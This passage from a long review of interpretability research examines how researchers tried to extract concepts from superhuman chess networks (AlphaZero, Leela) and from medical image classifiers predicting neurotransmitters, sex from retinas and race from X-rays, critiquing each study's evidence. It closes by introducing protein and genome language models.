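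Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were barely readable in any layer. The team also looked for patterns beyond the ones they had defined, using matrix factorisation, a simpler relative of the sparse autoencoder, to summarise each layer as 36 factors. Some factors in the early layers were easy to name. One marked possible diagonal moves, and another counted the enemy pieces that could reach each square. Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. These may include concepts that people lack, but the team notes that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, or that the later factors may make sense only when traced back to earlier ones.

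A difference from human play is not necessarily a discovery, either. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four training runs gave one reply for Black a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly favored a different reply. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good.

### How to find a concept without a label

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people do not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is free of irrelevant detail and that someone else can learn and use. Like most researchers who use probes, they assumed that AlphaZero's network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, called a concept vector. They could not label positions for a concept nobody knew, so they used AlphaZero's search to supply contrasting examples.

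From any position, the search produces a preferred line of moves and replies, along with many lines that it explored and rated lower. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference. For example, the preferred line might make White's pieces steadily more active. They record the network's activations after each move of both lines and solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

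where v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours vectors that use few activations. If the preferred line is better because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so the actual computation must rule it out, perhaps by requiring a minimum margin.

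Suppose a layer had only two activations. Along the preferred line they are (3, 1) and then (5, 3), and along the worse line they are (1, 2) and then (3, 2). The first activation is higher by 2 on the preferred line both times, while the second is lower by 1 and then higher by 1. With a required margin of 2, the solution is v = (1, 0), which gives the second activation no weight.

A real layer has thousands of activations, so a single pair of lines would leave far too many possible answers. The team therefore also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off later. They followed lines for 5 or 10 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and chose worse lines that AlphaZero had valued clearly lower or explored less. The starting positions came from 1,308 self-play games. The team kept the 3,974 positions where the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose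 different moves, since these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late.

The researchers first tested the method on human concepts. Vectors for strategic themes from a set of chess puzzles satisfied 92% of the constraints on new positions, and vectors for Stockfish's concepts satisfied 76%. Adding some of a theme's vector to AlphaZero's activations could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme, so the vectors can influence its moves.

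### The filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors applied to only one position or represented something familiar. The teachability filter kept only vectors that could help another network. For each vector, the team collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred line scores at least as high on that vector as a worse line at every step. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If the vector represented something useful, the student trained on prototypes should do better than this copy on the remaining prototypes. The filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

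The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of strong human players. The team ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games, although the boards themselves were about equally varied. For each concept vector v, the team then calculated

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

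The h's are k basic directions from the human games, the a's are k from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that reconstruct v most accurately. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct v more accurately than those from the human games. The team kept a vector only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of those that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 initial vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

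The novelty test uses activations from AlphaZero's network for both sets of games, so it compares the positions that arise in them, not what the players know. A grandmaster might fully understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games. Schut and colleagues also use "super-human knowledge" broadly, to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

The teachability filter selected the concepts most likely to be learnable. The rejected vectors probably included noise and things the student already knew, but may also have included ideas that are hard to teach. Even if people could learn every concept that passed the filter, we could infer little from this about AlphaZero's concepts in general.

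### What the grandmasters learned

The four participants were the grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One was rated between 2,600 and 2,700, and the others between 2,700 and 2,800. Working at home, they spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and two hours on a new set about the same concepts. Each set had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes did not give a wrong reason for it.

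Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, without saying which player was which. The numbers of puzzles below follow from those percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the answers come from only four people and are in groups of four on the same concept.

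The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as slow manoeuvres where a person would attack, which would help with any of its puzzles. The experiment with student networks guarded against this by training one copy on random positions. Having some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games would have provided a similar comparison.

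Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of good chess. In one endgame, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. One of the grandmasters objected that this was the worst practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero had trained against itself, which gave it no incentive to choose one drawing move over another.

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters through examples rather than verbal descriptions, because they thought explaining a new concept might require new vocabulary. They relied on the players' ability to generalise, much as students do from puzzles on a theme. An improved score therefore doesn't show whether a player learned what the vector represents or some other pattern in the examples.

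One of the more successful concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four moves at first and two of four afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, the player moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the cover around Black's king, then moved the bishop to the same square. Players already know this technique. The possibly new part was that the weakness made a queen sacrifice work several moves later, in a line that might never occur in the game.

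The team tried to clarify what the concepts meant by looking for statistical links to human concepts. They linked this concept most strongly to space (the amount of territory a side controls) and to recapturing pieces. But their map contains 29% of all possible links among 791 concepts, so each concept connects to more than 200 others on average. A link to space therefore does little to narrow down what a concept means.

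Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. It gives less weight than people do to material and early king safety, and more to space and active pieces. It also switches readily from one side of the board to the other. Similarly, Go programs revised the value of the shoulder hit and the early corner invasion, which players already understood. The examples therefore offer little support for the idea that superhuman play depends on concepts people cannot grasp, though the teachability filter would probably have removed such concepts.

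### Learned look-ahead in Leela

Probes of AlphaZero suggested that the network looks one move ahead. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that a Leela network can look further. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe this evidence and repeat the tests on new positions.

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles whose solutions involve a player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. They replaced the network's activations one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Cutting a single connection that carries information from this square back to the landing square of the first move also made the network much less likely to choose the correct first move. A probe could predict the second move from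 the activations with about 90% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. However, the team selected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and that were hard to solve without looking ahead, so the result does not show how much the network relies on look-ahead in ordinary positions.

Sandmann and colleagues studied what happens when the network gets a puzzle wrong. They passed the activations from intermediate layers straight to the part of the network that selects moves, to see what it would have played without the remaining layers. Playing strength rose from about 600 Elo after the first layer to about 2,270 for the full network. But in many puzzles, the activations from an intermediate layer led to the right move and the full network's final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", about 46% of which had solutions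 that ended in checkmate.

The look-ahead seemed to work in these positions too. The same squares and connection mattered, and probes predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of cases, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The correct moves were usually forcing, such as checks and captures, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The network mostly chose quiet moves instead.

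The researchers suspected that a general bias toward safe play, learned from ordinary games, was overriding the solution in the last layers. They tested this by adjusting activations near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92%.

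The experiment shows that caution affects these choices, but the cause may be less specific than the result suggests. The adjustment also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so there was no correct answer to recover in those cases. Puzzles reward aggression, so making the network more aggressive should help with them in general. Sandmann and colleagues also have no detailed account of how the network implements its caution.

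Even so, someone who had found the look-ahead and used it to predict the network's moves would have been wrong in thousands of positions, because they would have missed its preference for safety, which any chess player would understand. An interpretation can therefore identify a real mechanism and still give wrong predictions, even when no concept unfamiliar to humans is involved.

### Tracing one decision

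In a more ambitious project, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a decision through every layer of a newer Leela network. They replaced each part of the network with a version built from sparse features. Only a few features in each replacement are active at once, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the replacement learns to imitate what the part computes instead of copying its activations. The researchers then switched off features one at a time and recorded the effects on later features and the final move.

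Three chess players gave the two types of feature average scores of 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons. The team also wrote rules to check some of their interpretations. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. For a feature interpreted as squares from which the enemy queen threatened checkmate, the rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active. But the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covered, so it probably represents something narrower than its label.

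The main example is a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced several influences on that choice:

- Three features carried the information that the bishop protected the queen's destination. Cutting their connection to the bishop lowered the probability of checkmate to 23.4%.
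- Another feature marked squares that a black rook defended. Copying its activation to the queen's destination, as if the rook defended it, lowered the probability to 9.3%.
- A feature detected a white pawn near White's own king. Switching it off raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect.

The last result is surprising because the pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues think the pawn led the network to represent White's position as well defended and so give less priority to using the queen. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the measured effect, because it depends on the team's labels for a chain of features.

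Cutting the bishop's connection reduced the probability by only about five percentage points, so the network must also get this information in other ways. When the team subtracted the three features at twice their normal strength, the probability fell to 0.7%. But an intervention that strong may push the network into a state that never occurs in play, so it doesn't show that these features normally account for nearly all of the decision.

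The paper's main text gives no overall figure for how much of Leela's behaviour the method explains, and some features remain uninterpreted. Explaining one move also reveals little about the alternatives. Across a larger set of positions, the most influential features for the network's top two moves overlapped by 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network was confident. Explaining why it ranked one move above another therefore usually means tracing two largely separate sets of features.

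### Familiar concepts in randomised chess

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) do claim, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, that chess networks become alien. They examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search, and probed it for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). In the early layers, probes recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50–65%, where 50% is what guessing would give.

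The team also tested the network on Chess960, which randomises the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings are of little use. Experts labelled 240 positions. When the team trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, the best method's accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The paper describes the general drop as 10–20%, but the best method's scores for the six concepts fell by only 4 to 11 percentage points.

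Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers process positions in an increasingly alien way. The network's poor play in Chess960 supports the first conclusion. But because the network is not superhuman at Chess960, the lower scores there cannot show what happens beyond human skill.

The decline in later layers has a simpler explanation. McGrath and colleagues saw some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers and suggested that the network had already used them or had stored them in a less accessible form. A network close to choosing its move may no longer need a separate record of who controls the centre. The probes may also have had too few examples to learn from, which would explain why the most flexible type scored lowest. And this drop is between early and late layers of one network, whereas Olah's curve predicts a drop from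 weaker to stronger networks.

### The network's judgement and the search

Most of this research, like that on Go, concerns networks without search. McGrath and colleagues left search out to study what they call the intuitive side of chess. But AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from the network and the search together, and the two can disagree. In the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of the search that Leela uses in training would have gone to the correct move, even though the network alone rejected it.

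The boundary between calculation and judgement is also blurred. The network trains on the results of search, so some of what began as calculation becomes part of its judgement, including the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

Schut and colleagues used search to find vectors in the network. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the idea to Leela by training a sparse autoencoder to separate features that good and bad lines share from those that differ between them. Some selected features seemed to involve rook threats or protecting pieces. But when a simple classifier using all of the features labelled a line good, it was right only about 58% of the time. If good and bad lines were equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The features captured little of what made the search rank one line above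 another.

Reasons that come from search seem harder to explain than those that come from the network's judgement. A concept such as king safety applies to many positions, but a move that works only because of one reply ten moves later may teach a player nothing about the next game. In another of the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board and allowed an attack on its king because it had calculated a tactical answer. The grandmaster admired the idea but said it was hard to spot and that the threat would have been a real worry. Understanding why the move worked would not enable a person to calculate the answer during a game.

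Reasons from search are easier to check, though, because anyone who doubts a line can try a different reply and see how the program responds. Testing a claim about a feature requires access to the network and carefully designed interventions. The grandmasters could not try other replies because they saw only a selection of lines from searches of up to 10,000 simulations. Schut and colleagues suggest that future studies let players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them.

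## Microscope and medical images that experts cannot read

On some image tasks, trained people can only guess, while a network is usually right. Networks can identify the chemical that a fly's neuron releases, a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, and a patient's recorded race from an X-ray. The correct answers came from molecular tests or patient records, so researchers could train networks on tasks that nobody could do by eye. These networks classify images without search, so explaining them avoids one difficulty of explaining game programs. Even so, attempts to explain them have had very different results.

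### A neuron's transmitter from its synapses

Neurons signal to each other across junctions called synapses by releasing a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which may excite or inhibit the next cell. Biologists have used electron microscopes to map the connections in a fruit fly's brain, but the images do not directly show which transmitter a neuron uses. In larger animals, experts can tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses partly by the shape of the vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold the transmitter, but they can't do this reliably in insects. Identifying the transmitter with molecular methods can take weeks for each type of cell, and biologists knew it for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the adult fly's central brain.

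Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network to predict which of six transmitters a synapse releases from an image of the surrounding cube of tissue, 640 nanometres wide. The comment under Christiano's post described this work from a 2020 preprint. On 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons not used in training, the network's accuracy averaged 87% across the transmitters. When the team combined the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses by vote, the result was right for 94% of neurons. The figures for a second set of fly brain images were 78% and 91%.

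The vote included only neurons with more than 30 synapses. If the network's mistakes were independent, a majority vote over that many synapses would almost never be wrong, so the mistakes must cluster in particular neurons. For example, the network predicted dopamine for Kenyon cells, which use acetylcholine.

The network might also have learned to recognise where a synapse was instead of what it contained, because neurons that develop together mostly use the same transmitter. To check this, the team tested the network on synapses from brain regions or developmental families that were excluded from its training data, and accuracy stayed high.

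### Altering an image until the answer changes

Ordinary attribution maps did not help Eckstein and colleagues, because the highlighted areas were too large and varied too much. The team suspected that the maps were also picking up irrelevant differences, such as the angle of the synapse or the thickness of the slice. They turned to counterfactual images, which show what an input would look like if the network's answer were different. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, describe the method:

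1. For each pair of transmitters, such as GABA and acetylcholine, train a system called a cycle-GAN to turn images of one kind of synapse into images of the other. Part of the system tries to detect the fakes, which pushes the alterations to look realistic. The design makes it easy to leave most of the image alone, so the angle and background stay the same.
2. Run the original classifier on both versions. Keep the pair only if the classifier's answer is GABA for the real image and acetylcholine for the altered one.
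3. Use an attribution method to compare the two versions and mark the pixels whose change most affected the answer.
4. Copy the marked patch from the real image into the altered one and run the classifier again. If its answer returns to GABA, the patch contains something the classifier relies on. Look for the smallest patch that does this.

If x_R is the real image and x_C the counterfactual, the image in step 4 is

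x_H = m · x_R + (1 − m) · x_C

where m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. This is an intervention, and it also provides a way to score attribution methods. The score, from 0 to 1, is high if small patches are enough to change the classifier's output. On a two-dimensional version of the synapse task, patches chosen at random scored 0.41. Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, scored 0.28 when applied to single images, so it was worse than picking patches at random. The best method that compared the real and altered images scored 0.79.

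The team then had to look through the pairs to work out what had changed, and they wrote down only differences that appeared in both directions. For instance, when the system turned GABA synapses into acetylcholine ones, the cleft (the gap between the two cells) became brighter, and the reverse conversion made it darker. Some vesicles changed in width by less than a pixel, which would be nearly impossible to notice without a matching pair.

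Annotators who did not know the predicted transmitter measured 222 unaltered images to check whether these differences were real. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than GABA or glutamate synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses, and darker T-bars (T-shaped structures on the releasing side) than acetylcholine synapses.

The patches matter to the network, and the structures differ between transmitters. This doesn't prove that the network relies on the brightness of the cleft, because the patch containing the cleft also contains other things. Brightening only the cleft in a real image would test this more directly.

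The differences also account for only part of the network's success. A simple classifier that used three of the measured features to distinguish the three transmitters had a balanced accuracy of 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. The network's 87% is only roughly comparable, since the network chose between six transmitters and trained on far more data, while the classifier had only 219 synapses for training and testing. But Eckstein and colleagues conclude that their list of features is incomplete, which seems right.

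Nobody appears to have tested whether biologists could learn to sort fly synapses by eye. If careful measurements of the three features give only 0.52, people judging them by eye would probably do no better.

The method needs a separate cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, so six transmitters require 15. The system may reproduce only some of the differences between two classes, and the analysis leaves out images that the system fails to convert. The classes must also look fairly similar. The method can turn a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse, but probably not a mouse into a tree.

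### A patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The AUC for sex was 0.97. AUC is the same measure as the probe scores for Go terms, and here it means that, given random photographs of a man and a woman, the network would rate the man's as more male 97% of the time. Ophthalmologists do not learn to tell sex from these photographs and knew of no cue for it.

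The team produced attribution maps for 100 photographs and asked three ophthalmologists which parts of the eye the maps highlighted, without telling them what the network was predicting. For sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, 71% highlighted blood vessels, and half highlighted non-specific features. The team trained smaller, less powerful networks to make the maps, so the maps are only indirect evidence about the network that achieved 0.97.

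Korot and colleagues later suggested that the fovea, the spot responsible for the sharpest vision, also matters. The network they trained identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with foveal disease, although diseased eyes may differ in other ways as well. Together, the two studies implicated the optic disc, the vessels and the fovea, which are most of the visible features in a photograph of a healthy retina.

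### Why an attribution map shows where to look but not what is there

Grad-CAM illustrates the problem. It gives each channel k in a layer (a grid of activations, as in the Go networks) a weight α_k according to how strongly the channel affects the output, and then adds the channels together at each position (u, v):

map(u, v) = max(0, Σ α_k C_k(u, v))

Suppose one channel responds to dark tissue and another to dense blood vessels, and both have a weight of 1. At the edge of the optic disc, activations of 0.8 for darkness and 0.1 for vessels add up to a map value of 0.9. Activations of 0.1 for darkness and 0.8 for vessels also add up to 0.9, so the map doesn't show which feature the network responded to more strongly.

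An attribution map shows which region of an image influenced a network, but not which property of that region mattered. When a map of a street photograph highlights a wheel, viewers can infer the rest because they know what a wheel is and why it suggests a car. An ophthalmologist who sees a highlighted optic disc cannot tell whether its size, colour or edge, or the surrounding tissue, made the difference. Attribution maps therefore depend on the viewer's knowledge of the task and are least informative where people have no cue of their own. This would be true even if all the network's features were ordinary.

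### Turning the maps into measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by treating such pictures as a source of hypotheses instead of explanations. They trained their own network to identify sex using 3,306 retinal photographs. It performed much worse than Poplin and colleagues' network, with an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another.

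The researchers produced attribution maps and also altered photographs to make the network's output more strongly male or female. Making a photograph more "male" added thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels, and it made the optic disc sharper and more prominent. They turned these impressions into 14 specific claims, such as that men have more branches in their vessels or darker tissue around the optic disc.

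They then measured these properties in 100 new photographs, and nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant. Five of the nine were replicated in another 400 photographs. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much eyes vary in general.

| Men's eyes compared with women's | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
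| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker tissue around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five differences were smaller in the second set, most by two-thirds or more, as one would expect after picking the most promising results from a small sample. The altered photographs had suggested that men's optic discs were larger, brighter and sharper at the edge, but none of these differences was confirmed.

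Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Participants saw a man's eye and a woman's eye side by side and tried to pick the man's, in 100 pairs before training and 100 after. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| Group | Before training | After training |
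|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and improved by the same amount, so years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of telling male from female day-old chicks, which was thought to take long experience. Novices quickly matched professionals once researchers had identified and explained a simple distinguishing feature, so finding the cue may be much harder than learning to use it.

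The participants' task was almost exactly what an AUC measures, so their 66% can be compared with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues write that this is consistent with people having learned all the knowledge extracted from the network. But similar scores can come from different cues, and the verified differences seem too small to explain the improvement. If the number of branching points follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations would let someone who counted them perfectly choose the man's eye about 58% of the time. Adding the darker tissue as an independent cue would raise this to about 61%.

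The participants may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or the pairs in the test may have differed more than the 400 photographs did. A group that practised with feedback but wasn't told about the vessels would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the study didn't have one.

It is also uncertain whether the network relies on the five differences. The altered photographs suggest that it responds to vessels, but nobody varied only the number of branches or only the darkness of the tissue to see whether the network's answer changed. This doesn't matter much for teaching ophthalmologists, because the differences are real either way, but as an explanation of how the network works they are still hypotheses.

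Other ordinary measurements might narrow the gap with the strongest networks. According to Delavari and colleagues, Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 retinal properties, chosen from clinical knowledge, and classified sex correctly 77.9% of the time with a combination of them. That study did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences it found may be due to chance. A large gap remains between these results and an AUC of 0.97, and no published account explains it.

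### Recorded race from X-rays

The search for a cue has been least successful for race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) first reported that networks could identify a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists generally believed was almost impossible. The journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), defines race as the category patients chose for themselves and treats it as a social construct, not a biological one.

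In three large collections of chest X-rays, networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. Networks tested on X-rays from a different collection still had an AUC of at least 0.96. Networks also identified Black patients from chest CT scans, X-rays of the hand and neck, and, less accurately, mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues tested a long list of explanations. For some, they measured how well a suspected cue predicted race without the image. For others, they removed or damaged part of the image and checked whether a network could still predict race.

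| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from this alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from these alone | Up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | Predict race from these alone | Up to 0.65 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | Predict race from this alone | 0.50 |
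| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |
| Image quality | Add noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blur the image | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions highlighted by attribution maps | Cover them | At least 0.67 |

Scores barely differed between men and women or between age groups. They also did not fall much when networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. In most cases, networks scored almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole. Scores fell when the resolution dropped below 160 × 160 pixels, but they were still better than chance at 4 × 4 pixels.

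Networks could identify race from X-rays after either a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, or a high-pass filter, which does the opposite. Some of the high-pass images looked so featureless that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, but the networks still did well on them.

These tests rule out most simple explanations, but they are weaker evidence about how any one network works. The team trained new networks on the filtered images and on the separate patches. Those networks' success shows that fine detail, broad shapes and most parts of the image each contain information about race. A network trained on complete, unfiltered X-rays might use only some of that information. When the same information is available in many places, removing one source may have little effect on accuracy even if the network normally relies on it.

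A few of the results are also inconclusive. Some bone may have remained visible after the team removed the brightest areas. When they trained a network on data with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. The main text does not explain this drop. It may be due to a smaller training set, or disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

### Later explanations of the race result

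Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the information about race lay in brightness instead of anatomy. They reduced each X-ray to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, which discards all shapes and positions. AI could still identify race from the counts. This fits the earlier finding that small patches and badly degraded images were enough, and it helps explain why maps of important regions revealed so little. Average brightness had been useless in Gichoya and colleagues' tests, so the information must lie in how the shades are distributed. This does not explain why the distribution differs by race.

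The way hospitals take the pictures may explain how a network can predict a patient's race from them. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used counterfactual images to study a network that predicted whether a patient was Black. A panel of experts examined three properties that changed along with the prediction. One was volume in the upper lungs, and the network was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when this volume was larger. The panel knew of no racial difference in lung volume and thought social and environmental causes were more likely.

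The panel also discussed the height of the collarbones, which appear higher in portable X-rays, usually taken at the bedside with the patient lying down. If hospitals use portable machines more often for some groups, a network could learn to recognise the machine. But the panel's reasoning about bone density predicted the opposite of the relation it saw, and the panel did not fully explain this property.

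*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) supports the idea that technical settings affect how networks predict race, and reports that reducing their influence made networks less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of medical images in words, also looked for cues to race in chest X-rays, using a network trained on 5,000 images each from White, Asian and Black patients. It concludes that non-biological factors largely drive the network's predictions. That is plausible, but describing how two sets of images differ can't by itself show which differences a network relies on.

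This seems to conflict with Gichoya and colleagues' argument that patients in two of their collections were X-rayed in the same places and by the same procedures. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because one hospital can use portable machines for some patients and fixed ones for others. Similar patterns of machine use at several hospitals could also help a network succeed on new collections. It is less clear how this would explain the results with hand X-rays, mammograms and CT scans.

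Race is harder to predict from some kinds of medical images than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between groups of patients.

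Current evidence suggests that the networks use a mixture of cues, including technical settings, rather than a single hidden sign. Each proposed cue is easy to describe, but no published combination of them comes close to the networks' accuracy, and nobody seems to have shown that radiologists can learn the task.

### Why the attempts ended differently

People performed at or near chance on all three tasks, so differences in human skill cannot be why some networks were easier to explain than others. The location of the signal seems to have mattered more.

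| | Fly synapses | Sex from the retina | Race from X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the signal is | In small patches around the synapse | At least partly in the vessels and near the optic disc | Across the whole image |
| Measured causes | Three features confirmed in real images | Five differences confirmed in new photographs | Many candidates, all weak predictors |
| Intervention on the image | Swapped patches changed the network's answer | Altered photographs suggested vessels, with no test of individual features | Filtering and covering areas reduced accuracy but did not remove the signal |
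| Success with known cues | 0.52 for three transmitters (guessing: 0.33) | People chose correctly in 66% of pairs (guessing: 50%) | AUC of 0.65 (guessing: 0.5) |

Eckstein and colleagues knew roughly where to look because their network received only a small cube around each synapse, and biologists had already named the structures inside it. Once someone notices a difference in the shade of a cleft, it is easy to measure. Researchers can't narrow the search this way in an X-ray where almost any ninth of the image is enough for a prediction, and swapping one patch leaves the rest of the signal in place.

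People missed the cues that researchers have since found because the cues are faint. They are small differences in familiar properties, such as brightness, width or branching, and a network can combine thousands of measurements too slight for anyone to see. More such differences may account for the unexplained part of each network's performance. That part could also include properties that nobody has a name for, which the methods used here would struggle to reveal because each relies on a person to look at pictures and describe what has changed. Most of this work also compared only inputs with outputs. It did not look for features inside the networks with probes or sparse autoencoders, which researchers have used with other biological data.

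One way to measure how much of a network's performance the named cues leave unexplained is to train a second classifier on those cues alone and compare it with the network. If the second classifier performed as well, there would be little reason to suspect that the network uses an unfamiliar concept. Eckstein and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a method by Narayanaswamy and colleagues that includes this comparison. The method first alters an image repeatedly to exaggerate the differences between classes, which makes faint cues easier to spot. The three-feature test on fly synapses was a small version of the comparison, and it left most of the network's advantage over guessing unexplained.

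## Protein and genome models: features without a human label

Biologists can tell almost nothing by looking at a protein or DNA sequence, whereas they can at least see that something has changed between two pictures of a synapse. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters, often several hundred long. The order of the letters determines how the chain folds and what the protein does, but nobody can see the shape or function by reading the string. DNA has only four letters, and a human genome contains about three billion of them.

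A protein language model learns from amino-acid sequences, written as strings of letters, much as a text model learns from sentences. Researchers hide some of the letters and train the network to predict them from the rest. People can't do this by eye, so even a small model is superhuman at it. Researchers then use the network's activations to predict other properties of a protein, such as its structure or its location in the cell.

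Goodfire, an interpretability company, notes that genome models are harder to interpret than text models because people can't easily read their inputs or internal activations. A researcher can check whether a feature in an image model represents wheels by looking at photographs, but needs a database or an experiment to check whether a feature in a protein model represents a zinc-binding site. The studies below rely mainly on Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label stretches of proteins with their known functions and structures.

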